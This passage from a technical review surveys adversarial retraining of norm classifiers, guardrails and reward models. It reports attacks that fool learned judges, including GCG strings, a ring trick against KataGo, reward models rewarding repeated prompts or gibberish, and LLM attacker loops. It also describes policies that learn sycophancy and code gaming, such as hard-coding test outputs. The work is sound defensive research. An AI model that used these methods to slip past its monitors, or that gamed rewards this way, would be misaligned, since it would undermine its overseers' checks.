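Training one policy under a constraint can also cycle. In the earlier example, lawful work earns 10 and a shortcut earns 18. Here, the constraint permits the shortcut in at most 10% of episodes. The best policy always takes the shortcut when the penalty weight λ is below 8 and never takes it when λ is above 8. An algorithm that adjusts λ during training can therefore make the policy swing between these extremes. Kim and colleagues dampen the swings with a controller that also responds to how fast the violations are changing.

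The standard guarantees apply to a mixture of policies, as Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. To use the mixture, developers store every policy from the run and draw one at random whenever they need one. If one stored policy in ten always takes the shortcut and the others never do, the mixture exactly meets a 10% limit on taking the shortcut, but developers still have a one in ten chance of drawing a policy that always takes it. In practice they deploy the last policy, which the guarantees don't cover.

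Lu and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. In the example, let p be the probability of taking the shortcut and suppose the policy maximises

10 + 8p − λ·(p − 0.1) − 20·(p − 0.1)²

The best p is 0.3 at λ = 0, 0.2 at λ = 4 and 0.1 at λ = 8, so the policy moves smoothly to the limit as λ rises. When the policy is a table of probabilities or a log-linear function, the last policy provably converges, using on the order of 1/e⁶ gradient computations for an error of e. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 takes a million computations and an error of 0.01 takes a trillion. For neural networks, the only evidence comes from experiments, in which the method performed about as well as established ones.

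### Counting mistakes

If the norm is one of a finite list of rules, there is a limit on how many violations the classifier can miss. The halving algorithm keeps every rule that fits the labels so far and judges each new state by majority vote. When the vote is wrong, the correct label eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so ten mistakes reduce a list of 1,024 rules to one. *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (2019) gives the general bound on mistakes, log₂ of the number of rules, which holds whatever order the states arrive in. With 1,024 rules, at most 10 rounds can therefore produce a counterexample, even when the policy searches for errors.

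Without the vote, a classifier that adopts any single rule consistent with the data could need 1,023 corrections, because each counterexample may eliminate only the rule in use. Retraining one neural network on all past data is more like this than like halving. A vote among many differently trained networks is closer to halving, though it has no such proof.

For some lists of rules, a classifier can guarantee fewer mistakes than the halving bound. The Littlestone dimension is the smallest number of mistakes that any deterministic algorithm can guarantee, as *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) sets out. It never exceeds the halving bound. If the 1,024 rules are different speed limits, the dimension is 10, because a policy can keep choosing a speed in the middle of the range still in doubt. If each rule forbids exactly one of 1,024 acts, the dimension is 1, because the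 classifier can permit everything until the first violation reveals the rule.

These bounds hold only if the true rule is on the list and the labeller is always right, since a single wrong label can eliminate the true rule. They also become useless for large models. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each has up to 2^16,000,000 possible settings, so the halving bound allows up to 16 million mistakes.

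### False alarms leave no evidence

Halving gets the correct label after every decision, but the retraining loop gets no labels for states that the policy avoids. The classifier can still miss at most 10 violations, because each one is discovered and halves the list. There is no such limit on false alarms like the one on the park path, which the classifier can repeat on every trip.

Learning theorists call this one-sided feedback "apple tasting", after a model that Helmbold and colleagues introduced in 2000. A learner must taste or discard each apple, and finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. For a norm classifier, tasting an apple corresponds to permitting a state. Tasting a bad apple is then a missed violation, and discarding a good one is a false alarm. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) works out how many mistakes are unavoidable.

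The cure is to permit some forbidden states on purpose, to see what the labeller makes of them. Take an algorithm that would make at most m missed violations and at most a false alarms under full feedback. Helmbold and colleagues showed how to convert it into one that makes, over n decisions with one-sided feedback, an expected total of at most

m + 2·√(n·a)

The square root comes from balancing violations caused by testing against false alarms caused by mistaken prohibitions. If the learner tests each forbidden state with probability q, it makes up to q·n tests over n decisions, and each may be a real violation. Each of the a mistaken prohibitions survives for about 1/q occurrences before a test exposes it, which adds a/q false alarms. The sum q·n + a/q is smallest at q = √(a/n), where it equals 2·√(n·a). Halving makes at most 10 mistakes of either kind. Counting those mistakes, the bound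 is about 642 over 10,000 decisions, with tests on roughly 3% of the forbidden states, and about 6,335 over a million. The bound on the error rate therefore falls from 6.4% to 0.6%, even though the total grows.

This arithmetic counts a violation and a false alarm as equally bad, but for social norms they rarely are. Developers can avoid the problem by testing in a simulator, or by describing the forbidden state to the labeller without having the agent enter it, so that a test takes up labelling time instead of causing harm. They should also withhold the task reward from test episodes, or the policy may learn to attempt forbidden acts in order to be tested.

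Some kinds of norm require more testing than others. Raman and colleagues prove that when the true rule is in the class, the unavoidable number of mistakes is either constant, proportional to √n or proportional to n. A norm that forbids one act out of infinitely many is easy to learn because the classifier can permit everything until the first violation. A norm that permits only one act out of infinitely many leads to about √n mistakes, although the two are equally easy under full feedback. Learning a long list of prohibitions from the policy's own conduct is therefore much more practical than learning a short list of permissions. For a finite set of rules, the number of mistakes is always constant but can be large. If exactly one of 1,024 acts is lawful, a classifier that permits every act not yet ruled out may have to allow 1,023 violations first. When the labels contain errors, the number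 of mistakes beyond those of the best available rule grows at least as fast as √n, even for simple classes.

The tests do not have to be random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that a fixed procedure can learn any class that is learnable under full feedback, with a bound that always holds instead of holding on average. Choosing the order of the tests also helps. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner decide which state to judge next, as developers can when they audit a classifier. For some classes, the learner then makes no more than about log n mistakes. The number remains near √n, however, for a prohibition that may have a single exception anywhere, because testing one forbidden state gives no information about the others. Auditing forbidden states helps when exceptions come in groups, as they would if the classifier had mistaken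 every paved path for a flower bed.

### Who leads and who follows

So far the policy has finished training before the classifier changes. The outcome can differ if both adapt at once. Researchers have studied why in the field of strategic classification, which deals with people who adjust their data to get a favourable decision, such as loan applicants who open credit cards to raise their credit scores.

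*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the side that updates less often becomes the leader. If a company changes its spam filter once a year, spammers adapt to the filter. But if it retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers have to choose emails that will get through after the filter has adapted to them. The classifier leads in the six-step loop, but it would follow if developers updated it many times for each small change in the policy.

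When one side's gain is the other's loss, moving second is never worse than moving first. Suppose the classifier can block only one of two loopholes, A and B. If it moves first, the policy uses the other loophole and always succeeds. If it moves second, it blocks whichever loophole the policy has chosen. When the classifier can block both, the order makes no difference.

Both sides can benefit when the classifier follows. Zrnic and colleagues analyse a linear model that predicts an outcome from features that people can shift by a limited amount. By their formulas, if the true coefficients have length 1 and people can shift their features by up to 2 units, having the model follow instead of lead cuts its avoidable error from 0.40 to 0.25 and raises people's gain from 0.40 to 0.50. When people lead, they shift by only 1 unit because they anticipate that a larger shift would make the retrained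 model rely less on those features. A policy shows this restraint only if its training covers the classifier's reactions, which ordinary reinforcement learning against the current classifier does not. Anticipating an algorithm's reactions can also be dangerous, as when some ride-hailing drivers logged off together to make the pricing algorithm detect a shortage, then returned when fares rose.

Having the classifier follow the policy also has a drawback for safety, because a classifier that has closely tracked one policy is suited to that policy. If developers then freeze the classifier and train a new policy against it, the classifier is leading again, and it may have blocked only the loophole the earlier policy was using when the classifier was frozen.

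Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, consider people who cannot see the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. If each classifier has 0.9 times the weight of the one after it, hiding the current classifier can increase the number of mistakes by a factor of up to about 10, depending on how many different starting points can lead to the same disguise. A policy that carries over from round to round may likewise respond partly to earlier classifiers. This is another reason to restart the policy in each round, in addition to those that Wolf and colleagues found.

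### When retraining is stable

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, give a condition under which retraining on the latest data does settle down. Let θ_k be the classifier's weights in round k, and D(θ_k) the distribution of data that results when the policy has adapted to them. Retraining chooses

θ_{k+1} = argmin over θ of E_{z∼D(θ_k)} [ ℓ(z; θ) ]

where ℓ is the loss on an example z. Three numbers determine what happens:

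- ε, the sensitivity, is the furthest the data can move when the weights move by one unit. The distance between distributions is the least work needed to reshape one into the other.
- β, the smoothness, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the weights or the data change.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the minimum curvature of the loss, and measures how firmly the data hold the weights to one best value.

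Each round of retraining multiplies the weights' distance from the stable point by at most ε·β/γ. If ε is smaller than γ/β, this factor is below 1 and the weights converge to that point. With ε = 0.2 and β = 2γ, the factor is 0.4, and five rounds remove about 99% of the distance. If ε rises to 0.5, the factor reaches 1 and convergence is no longer guaranteed. Perdomo and colleagues also construct examples in which retraining never converges when any one of the conditions fails.

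In one of their examples, a model predicts a single number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A fully trained policy facing a block behaves the same way. When the score of loophole A rises from just below the threshold to just above it, the policy abandons A completely, so a tiny change in the weights moves all the data and no finite ε exists.

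Developers can make the policy shift more gradually from A to B by using a penalty instead of a block and by rewarding the policy for some randomness. Mixing in old data also helps. If only a fifth of the training data comes from the latest policy and the rest is fixed, ε falls to a fifth of its value. But neural networks lack strong convexity, so for them the condition is a guide to what helps and doesn't guarantee convergence. Even where the condition does guarantee convergence, the number of samples the proof requires per round grows exponentially with the number of features.

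### Stable and still wrong

A stable classifier is the best one for the behaviour it brings about, but a different classifier might do better once the policy had adapted to that one. In the delivery example, the final classifier is stable, but one that permitted route 4 would be better. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable point and the best point are close together when ε is small compared with γ, so their result again doesn't cover a policy that responds in jumps.

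Chen, Liu and Podimata (2020), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, prove that the two goals can conflict. In their example, the developer chooses between two spam filters, h and h′, and senders can alter their emails slightly. The table gives each filter's expected error rate on emails adapted to h and on emails adapted to h′.

| Filter | Emails adapted to h | Emails adapted to h′ |
|---|---|---|
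| h | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| h′ | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The better choice is h, because senders adapt to whichever filter is in use, and after they adapt h has an error rate of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for h′. Stackelberg regret compares the developer's errors with those of the best fixed filter after senders have adapted to that filter. External regret compares them with the errors the best fixed filter would have made on the emails that actually arrived. A developer who always uses h has no Stackelberg regret but an external regret of 0.15 per round, because h′ would have made fewer errors on the same emails. Always using h′ brings external regret to zero but gives a Stackelberg regret of 0.05 per round, and no sequence of choices keeps both low.

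The theorem of Kim and colleagues relies on external regret but still gives a guarantee about a policy that has adapted. The guarantee holds because the true constraint is among the candidates and remains correct however the policy responds. Neither h nor h′ has this property. The conflict therefore matters when no available classifier fully captures the norm, which is likely for a norm such as honesty.

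Chen and colleagues offer an algorithm that keeps Stackelberg regret low. Because senders can alter an email only slightly, the developer can work out how many other filters would have performed without trying them. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can change its behavior completely, so the developer cannot use this shortcut. Retraining on collected data will not find the better filter either, because h′ has the lower error in both columns. A developer who starts with h therefore switches to h′ after one round and stays there. To find out that h is better, the developer has to train a policy against each filter and compare the results.

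## Does the robustness hold against new attackers?

The surest way to test whether retraining has made a classifier harder to beat is to train a policy against it. Most experiments test the retrained classifier against some attacker, but the choice of attacker varies. This matters because a classifier that stops all earlier attacks may still fail against a new one.

### Three measures of robustness

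Suppose the loop has taught the delivery robot's classifier to block routes through the gardens and the flower bed. Its resistance to old attacks is the share of those known violations that it now catches. To measure its resistance to a new attacker, developers freeze the classifier, train a new policy that took no part in the earlier rounds, and count how often that policy breaks the norm. The attack cost is the amount of training, computing power or human time the new attacker needs before it succeeds.

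Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, study programs that play the board game Go. They define attack cost as the least computing power needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games, and often express it as a fraction of the computing power used to train the defender. Experiments can give only an upper limit on attack cost, because nobody can try every way of training an attacker. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) applies a similar measure to language models, and reports that larger models take more effort to attack but are not safer to the same degree.

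Making loopholes harder to find helps only if the next policy is trained for too few steps to find one. If a policy needs 1 million training steps to find a loophole in the original classifier and 5 million in the retrained one, a new policy trained for 50 million steps will probably still learn to use a loophole in the retrained classifier.

### People attacking text classifiers

The early multi-round experiments used people as attackers. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, 2019) trained a classifier to detect offensive messages, defined as messages that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger online. This is a social norm, so the study comes close to adversarial retraining of a norm classifier, except that no policy takes part. Crowdworkers tried to write offensive messages that the classifier would pass as safe. They could earn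 up to five points per session and had two tries at each point. The researchers retrained the classifier three times, once after every 1,000 successful messages, on all the data so far.

The table gives each classifier's F1 score on held-out messages from each round, mixed with safe ones. F1 combines the share of offensive messages the classifier catches with the share of the messages it flags that are offensive. A perfect score is 100.

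| Classifier | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrained after round 1 | 71.8 | 0 | 32.1 |
| Retrained after round 2 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 0 |
| Retrained after round 3 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 |
| Trained on 3,000 offensive messages written without a target | 68.6 | 31.8 | 13.7 |

The zeros are by design, because workers could submit only messages that had fooled both the original classifier and the latest one. The classifiers in the last two rows were trained on the same number of new offensive messages, but the one that learned from attacks did far better on rounds 2 and 3. This shows resistance only to old attacks, since its training data contained other messages from the same rounds.

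The workers' scores are better evidence about new attacks. Their scores averaged 4.56 points out of 5 against the original classifier, 2.56 against the one retrained once and 1.6 against the one retrained twice. The share of messages that got through fell from 74.3% to 31.1% and then 18.3%. Part of this drop came from the classifier flagging more messages of every kind. On the original test set, the share of its flags that were correct fell from 85% to 71% over the three retrainings.

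Instead of testing the final classifier with another round of single messages, the researchers let workers reply to a conversation. This allowed remarks that are offensive only in context, such as telling someone who loves to read that "reading the menu doesnt count". The average score rose to 2.89. The classifier had no access to the conversation, so no number of single-message rounds could have prepared it. The size of the setback is uncertain, because an appendix reports that 76.8% of these messages got through, and with two tries per point, that rate would give a score of about 4.7 rather than 2.89.

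Three rounds may also be too few to judge the method. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) ran 20 rounds on the task of deciding whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. One group of workers tried to fool a model that the researchers updated after every round, a second group attacked a model that never changed, and a third wrote examples with no model to fool. Each group wrote 550 examples per round about the same ten paragraphs. Experts wrote about 1,000 test examples not aimed at any model.

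For the first four rounds, the ordinary examples produced the most accurate model. By round 20, however, the model trained on attacks against an updated target made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary examples. It was 84.4% accurate, which implies about 79% for the model trained on ordinary examples. People scored 93.2%. The model trained on attacks against a fixed target fell in between the two trained models. The attacks on the updated target were also the most varied, and workers fooled that target less often as the rounds went on.

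The improvement was limited to the ten paragraphs. On two established test sets with other texts, the final models from all three groups did about as well as the starting model. A norm classifier retrained for 20 rounds in one environment could likewise improve greatly there without improving elsewhere.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, measured how many minutes an attack took. Their classifier screened a language model's proposed continuations of a story and had to reject any that introduced an injury. They first trained it on ordinary stories, then added to the training data attacks that contractors wrote by hand, then automatic paraphrases of those attacks, and finally attacks that contractors wrote with a tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

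With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find an injury that the original classifier missed and 26 minutes to find one that the final classifier missed. Without it, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes. The final classifier also resisted attacks aimed at earlier classifiers, while attacks aimed at it worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. This suggests that most of its remaining weaknesses existed before retraining but nobody had found them.

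Ordinary testing could not detect this progress. On 100,033 new story snippets, 2,447 of which contained injuries, each version of the classifier missed two or three. Reading at random would turn up a miss about once in 50,000 snippets, but a contractor with the tool could produce one in less than half an hour. How robust the classifier looked depended partly on who was attacking it. The contractors' later finds tended to be borderline cases, such as an implied death, but the researchers found more blatant ones when they used the tool themselves.

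Redwood Research, which ran the project, had hoped for a system that, as far as it could tell, never produced an injury. Its September 2022 retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, acknowledges that the project fell short of that goal.

### Replacing people with a search algorithm

An algorithm can attack a text classifier far more often than people can. One standard method, GCG, uses the classifier's gradients to choose a string of text that changes its output. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) used GCG to attack classifiers before and after adversarial training. For a model of a given size, when the defender used twice as much computing power, the attacker needed more, but less than twice as much. Larger models reduced the attacker's advantage, and if that trend continued, attack would eventually take more computing power than defence.

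The same experiments tested whether spam classifiers trained on attack strings at the end of a message could resist strings placed elsewhere. Larger classifiers also resisted strings placed nine-tenths of the way through, but no classifier of any size reliably resisted strings at the beginning.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) extends this work by measuring how much computing power a defence needs to push the attack's success rate below 10%. The smallest spam classifiers went through 60 rounds and the largest through 5, so that the total computing power used was similar. The computing power needed grew with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.60, so a model 100 times as large needed about 16 times as much. As a share of the computing power used for the model's original training, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

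That takes little compute, but the attack in the test was a longer run of the one used in training. When the researchers trained the classifiers on a weaker attack that tried random strings, none reached the target. Similarly, in adversarial retraining, a classifier trained only against half-trained policies may offer little resistance to a fully trained one, which is a reason to train the policy fully in step 1 of the loop.

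### Nine rounds of Go

Tseng and colleagues ran the most thorough test with a trained attacker, using KataGo, an open-source Go program far stronger than any human, as the defender. Earlier researchers had trained an attacker that beat KataGo in 97% of games with one trick. Go players capture stones by surrounding them. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo does not detect the threat in time. An amateur would escape by capturing the small group first, and the attacker is otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it.

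Before each move, KataGo searches through possible continuations. This search is measured in visits, each roughly one more look at a possible line of play. With a single visit, the program relies on its neural network alone. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits, so a lack of ordinary skill doesn't explain why a defender loses at 512.

In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues first trained the defender, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker against the improved defender. The defender's training data also included its games from all earlier rounds. It soon beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it beat the older attackers too.

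The researchers then trained a fresh attacker against the final defender. It started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned the ring trick, and it had never played against the intermediate defenders. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. A second fresh attacker used 9% and won 91%. Both found new versions of the ring trick, even though the defender had just trained for nine rounds against that family of attacks.

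Judged by attack cost, the defence looks better at high visits. When the defender had 4,096 visits, the two fresh attackers won only 4% and 5% of games, whereas the original attacker had won 97% against the original KataGo. But the loop's own ninth attacker, which the defender never trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, after using 26% of the defender's computing power. At 256 visits, there was no sign that the cost had risen. The first fresh attacker was winning more than 60% of games sooner than the original attacker had learned to exploit the original KataGo.

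KataGo's developer had tried a simpler defence, adding positions from known attacks to the program's regular training. This cut one attacker's success rate from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits and another's from 91% to 0% at 512 visits. A newly trained attacker then won 75% of games against the improved program at 4,096 visits, again with a ring.

### When the loop's own attacker is weak

In rounds 5, 6 and 8 of the nine, the defender looked much stronger than it was. The attacker in each of those rounds made little progress once the defender had 16 or more visits, but the ninth attacker later beat all three defenders, even at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had probably got stuck refining the first idea that half worked. Two of them had also had relatively little training. The attack half of the loop took 5,114 days of processor time, compared with 282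 for the defence half, so it was very tempting to stop early.

A stuck attacker also gives the defender little to learn from. *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (2025) shows this in a training loop for models that handle both images and text. Without the stage that prepares the attacker before the first round, the attacker rarely earned a reward and training stagnated. The share of attacks that succeeded against the final defender rose from 0.6% to 9.3% on one benchmark and from 3.0% to 42.0% on another.

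A successful attacker creates a different problem, because it tends to repeat a trick that works. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained one language model to attack another over 12 rounds, rewarding it only for success. In all three runs, the variety of attacks it wrote for a given request fell to little more than 60% of the starting level, while its success rate against the original defender rose by between 58 and 81 percentage points. Two of the runs became more varied before they narrowed, so a loop of three or four rounds might avoid the problem. In a longer loop, the loop's own attacker can be the strongest available and still test the defender against only a few kinds of attack.

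Even a newly trained attacker can be too weak to show whether a classifier is robust. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), six reinforcement-learning agents with different defences each faced 432 versions of the same attacker, trained with different settings. The lists of the strongest 5% against each defence, about 22 versions, had little overlap. An attacker that beat the old classifier may therefore fail against the new one only because its settings no longer suit the target.

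### Newer loops with language models

Since 2025, several groups have run such loops with language models as both attacker and defender, then tested the defenders on attacks from outside the loop. Most of these defenders are chat models that learn to refuse harmful requests. The tests therefore show how well this kind of training transfers to new attacks, but most don't test a separate classifier.

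The results are better than in Go, though uneven. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacker and a defender together, which cut the success rates of two established attack methods that write readable prompts from 45.0% to 7.2% and from 48.8% to 10.0%. GCG, whose strings usually look like gibberish, still succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 61.6%. The attacker used in training wrote readable prompts, so the defence carried over best to similar attacks.

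Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, gave their attacker no examples of known tricks, so it had to discover its own. One cycle reduced the average harm score by 43.2% across five kinds of attack that were not in the defender's training. An otherwise identical defender that trained on a single fixed family of attacks did not generalise like this. The defender improved least against the attacks that differed most from its training. The harm score fell by only 20–28% for an attacker that reads each refusal and tries again, and on one of the two benchmarks, translating requests into rarely spoken languages worked slightly better than before.

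The study closest to a norm classifier is *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, November 2026). It trained a guardrail, a language model that approves or rejects each action an agent proposes, such as a bank transfer. The guardrail's weights never change. Instead, after each round, another model revises the guardrail's written instructions based on which harmful actions got through and which legitimate tasks failed. The attacker revises its own instructions in the same way, and each side took four turns. To avoid forgetting, each side practises against a mixture of its opponent's past versions, chosen to expose the practising side's current weaknesses.

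The researchers then tested the finished guardrail with a different language model as the attacker, on tasks that were not used in the loop. The attacker could adapt its approach after each rejection. Averaged over three agents, it achieved 78.4% of harmful goals in at least one of five attempts without a guardrail and 14.1% with one.

The training rounds account for little of that drop. For the agent that was easiest to attack, the attack success rate fell from 95.0% to 22.8% with a guardrail that had only its original instructions and gave a fixed message when it rejected an action. After all the rounds, the rate was 22.1%. The main benefit of the rounds was that the agent finished 86.1% of its legitimate tasks while under attack, up from 64.0%, because the guardrail had learned to explain its rejections without helping the attacker. Explanations from an untrained guardrail had made attacks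 more successful.

Most of the improvement within the loop came early. On the training tasks, average success over all versions of the attacker fell from 51.0% to 36.5% after the guardrail's first revision and to 32.7% after its second. Still, each new version of the attacker did better than the last against the guardrail it faced. Man and colleagues ran each variant of the loop only once and note that an attacker optimised at length against the finished guardrail may find failures that their test did not.

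### How far this applies to norm classifiers

Human attackers and reward-seeking policies find different mistakes. The contractors who attacked the injury classifier could write any sentence they liked, and any miss counted. Many of those misses would never become loopholes, because a policy could not reach them or would get no reward from them. The success rates of human attackers therefore probably overstate the danger.

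The contractors' effort, however, is a poor guide to a policy's effort. Raising the time per success from 13 minutes to 26 is a real obstacle for a contractor, but a similar doubling may mean only a longer training run for a policy that can practise for millions of steps without getting tired. The Road Runner agent, which took 16 million frames to find a way past the Atari Blocker, is the most similar to such a policy among the attackers in these experiments and those described earlier.

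The Go attackers were as persistent as a policy searching for loopholes, but their target was a player. A player has to choose well throughout a game and learns largely from who won at the end. A norm classifier only has to judge the state in front of it, and a labeller can tell it exactly which state it misjudged, which should make each correction easier to learn. In Go, a successful attack is also always possible with enough effort, since anyone who can train a stronger program will win. A norm classifier might have no loopholes left, in which case more training wouldn't help the attacker.

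The Go results are more worrying for classifiers. The defences held up best when the program could search for a long time, and every defender remained vulnerable when limited to a single visit. An ordinary neural classifier processes its input in one pass, so it resembles the single-visit program more than the one that withstood new attackers at 4,096 visits. A language model that reasons before classifying may have some of the advantage of search, though none of these experiments tested that.

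The defender also learned narrowly. To a human player, the nine attackers were using the same trick, so anyone who could defend against one could defend against them all. The network had to learn each version almost separately. If a norm classifier learns about deception in the same way, it could recognise every lie from nine rounds and still miss one in the tenth that any labeller would spot at once.

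How much a new attacker matters also depends on what developers do next. If they deploy the last policy and stop training it, the classifier only has to hold up against that policy. But they are likely to reuse the classifier with a newer model or a different task, and each new training run is then a new attacker. Before reusing the classifier, they can test it by training several policies against a frozen copy, with different starting models and exploration settings, and having a labeller check what those policies do.

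## How does this compare with adversarial training of reward models?

When developers train a language model against a reward model, training reinforces whatever outputs score high, including those the reward model overrates. Much of the evidence on how to harden a learned judge therefore comes from reward models.

The idea dates from 2016, when Amodei, Olah and colleagues pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a learning system can search for ways to earn undeserved reward, while the reward function is fixed and cannot respond. They proposed making the reward function an agent too, which would explore the environment for situations that the learning system rates as high in reward but a person labels as low. They compared this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and another learns to spot them. The reward agent would have to be more powerful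 than the learning system "in a somewhat subtle sense" that they did not define, and they did not build the system.

They also suggested combining several reward functions, for example by taking the lowest score, but warned that some bad behaviour might score well on all of them. This warning applies to the best-known method that followed.

### An attacker that looks for disagreement

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, thought human labels would be too expensive for this search, so they used a second reward model instead. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a separate language model as the attacker. For a prompt x, the attacker writes a response y and earns

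R₁(x, y) − λ·R₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x), and R₁(x, y) − C otherwise

where R₁ is the target, R₂ is the second reward model and T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives to an ordinary model's responses to the same prompt. The constant C is large enough that a response below this average always earns less than one above it. Both models' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10, a response that R₁ scores at 1 and R₂ at −2 earns 21, while a response that both score at 2 earns −18. The attacker therefore learns to write text that R₂ scores very low and R₁ scores above average.

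A filter keeps the responses that beat T(x) and have an R₁ − λ·R₂ value more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. Bukharin and colleagues pair each one with an ordinary response that has an above-average R₁ score for the same prompt, and label the ordinary response as better. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original training data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it. They repeat this until the attack no longer works, which took two rounds.

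Since nobody checks the labels, the method works only if disagreement between the two models is a sign of low quality. The researchers tested this in a simulation, with a much larger reward model as the standard of quality. Disagreement was almost unrelated to quality among ordinary responses (a correlation of −0.05), but among the attacker's responses the correlation was −0.70. Disagreement is thus informative only when it is extreme, which is why the filter matters. Without the filter, the share of attacks that met a strict standard of success fell from 93% to 73%. When the two models had equal weight in the attacker's reward, it fell to 16%.

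The researchers then attacked three of the best reward models of the time. Human judges, who did not know which method had produced each response, agreed that the attacker's response was worse in 100% of cases for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. The 70B Nemotron model accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the 340B model accepted responses without punctuation.

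In these tests, an ordinary policy trained for three times as long as was useful succeeded as an attacker in only 18% to 24% of cases, because its responses were often good apart from a quirk such as excessive formatting. A norm-classifier loop that uses an ordinary policy as its attacker may therefore miss weaknesses that a purpose-built attacker would find. Human judges confirmed 83% of the attacks on the 70B model, but Llama 405B confirmed only 24%, so a model labeller in step 3 of the loop could miss as many.

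### What the retraining achieved

Policies trained against the hardened reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a conventional one. Their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was stability.

Adversarial training took 672 GPU-hours on A100s, compared with 224 for conventional training. Each round takes 192 GPU-hours to train an attacker and 32 to train a reward model, which together equal a whole conventional run. Downstream performance was best with about 1,000 adversarial examples and declined when more were added, probably because the examples were too alike and the reward model overfitted to them. A norm classifier could overfit in the same way if a policy settles on one loophole and supplies thousands of near-copies of it.

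The attack's failure after two rounds shows only that this method of producing an attacker had stopped working. In Go, the defender also beat the attackers it had trained against, but then lost to new ones. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, note that Bukharin and colleagues did not test their reward models against standard attacks. Tamber and colleagues ran attacks that edited a rejected response, up to 512 times, until the reward model scored it above the preferred one. Training on word swaps chosen with the model's gradients cut the success rate of attacks using such swaps from 95.3% to 68.3%. But swaps suggested by another language model still succeeded 97.0% of the time, down from 99.3%. Combining four kinds of adversarial training did not lower this rate further, although the attack then needed more edits.

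The hardened models were still useful for training. A language-model judge preferred responses from policies trained on the combined version in about 46% of comparisons, versus 39% to 43% for policies trained on the unhardened model. A policy in training doesn't edit one response hundreds of times, so a reward model can be better to train on even if a deliberate attack still breaks it easily.

### Reading the reward model's internal activity

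An attack on a reward model produces responses with the same high score as good ones, so the score alone cannot tell them apart. Beigi and colleagues looked for the difference inside the model. Their method, Adversarial Reward Auditing, is the one with the frozen reward model R and the separate auditor. The auditor, a small network, reads the last layer of activity before the score and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. A "hacker" policy trains for a reward of

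R(x, y) + λ·ln A(x, y)

together with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. It earns most from a response that has a high score and looks genuine to the auditor.

The auditor's examples of genuine responses are those that people preferred in the reward model's original data. To find exploits among the hacker's responses, the researchers calculate

S = (1 − C)·G

where G is the margin by which the response outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C measures whether the response differs from the rejected one in the same direction, within the reward model's activity, as the preferred one does. If the preferred response scores 2, the rejected one 1 and the hacker's 4, then G is 2. With C = 0.9 the value of S is 0.2, and with C = 0.1 it is 1.8, which makes the response a likely exploit.

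Most of the useful information was in G. An auditor trained with G alone ranked a genuine response above an exploit 78% of the time, compared with 82% for the full formula and 50% for guessing. G is similar to the selection rule for norm classifiers, which picks states that earn more than any known lawful behaviour.

When the real policy trains, its reward is R·A^γ, with γ set to 2 or 3. At γ = 2, a response with the average A for genuine responses (0.89) keeps 79% of its reward, while one with the average for exploits (0.21) keeps 4%. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing visible tests by tricks such as hard-coding the expected output.

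| Training | Sycophancy | Response length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Unchanged reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
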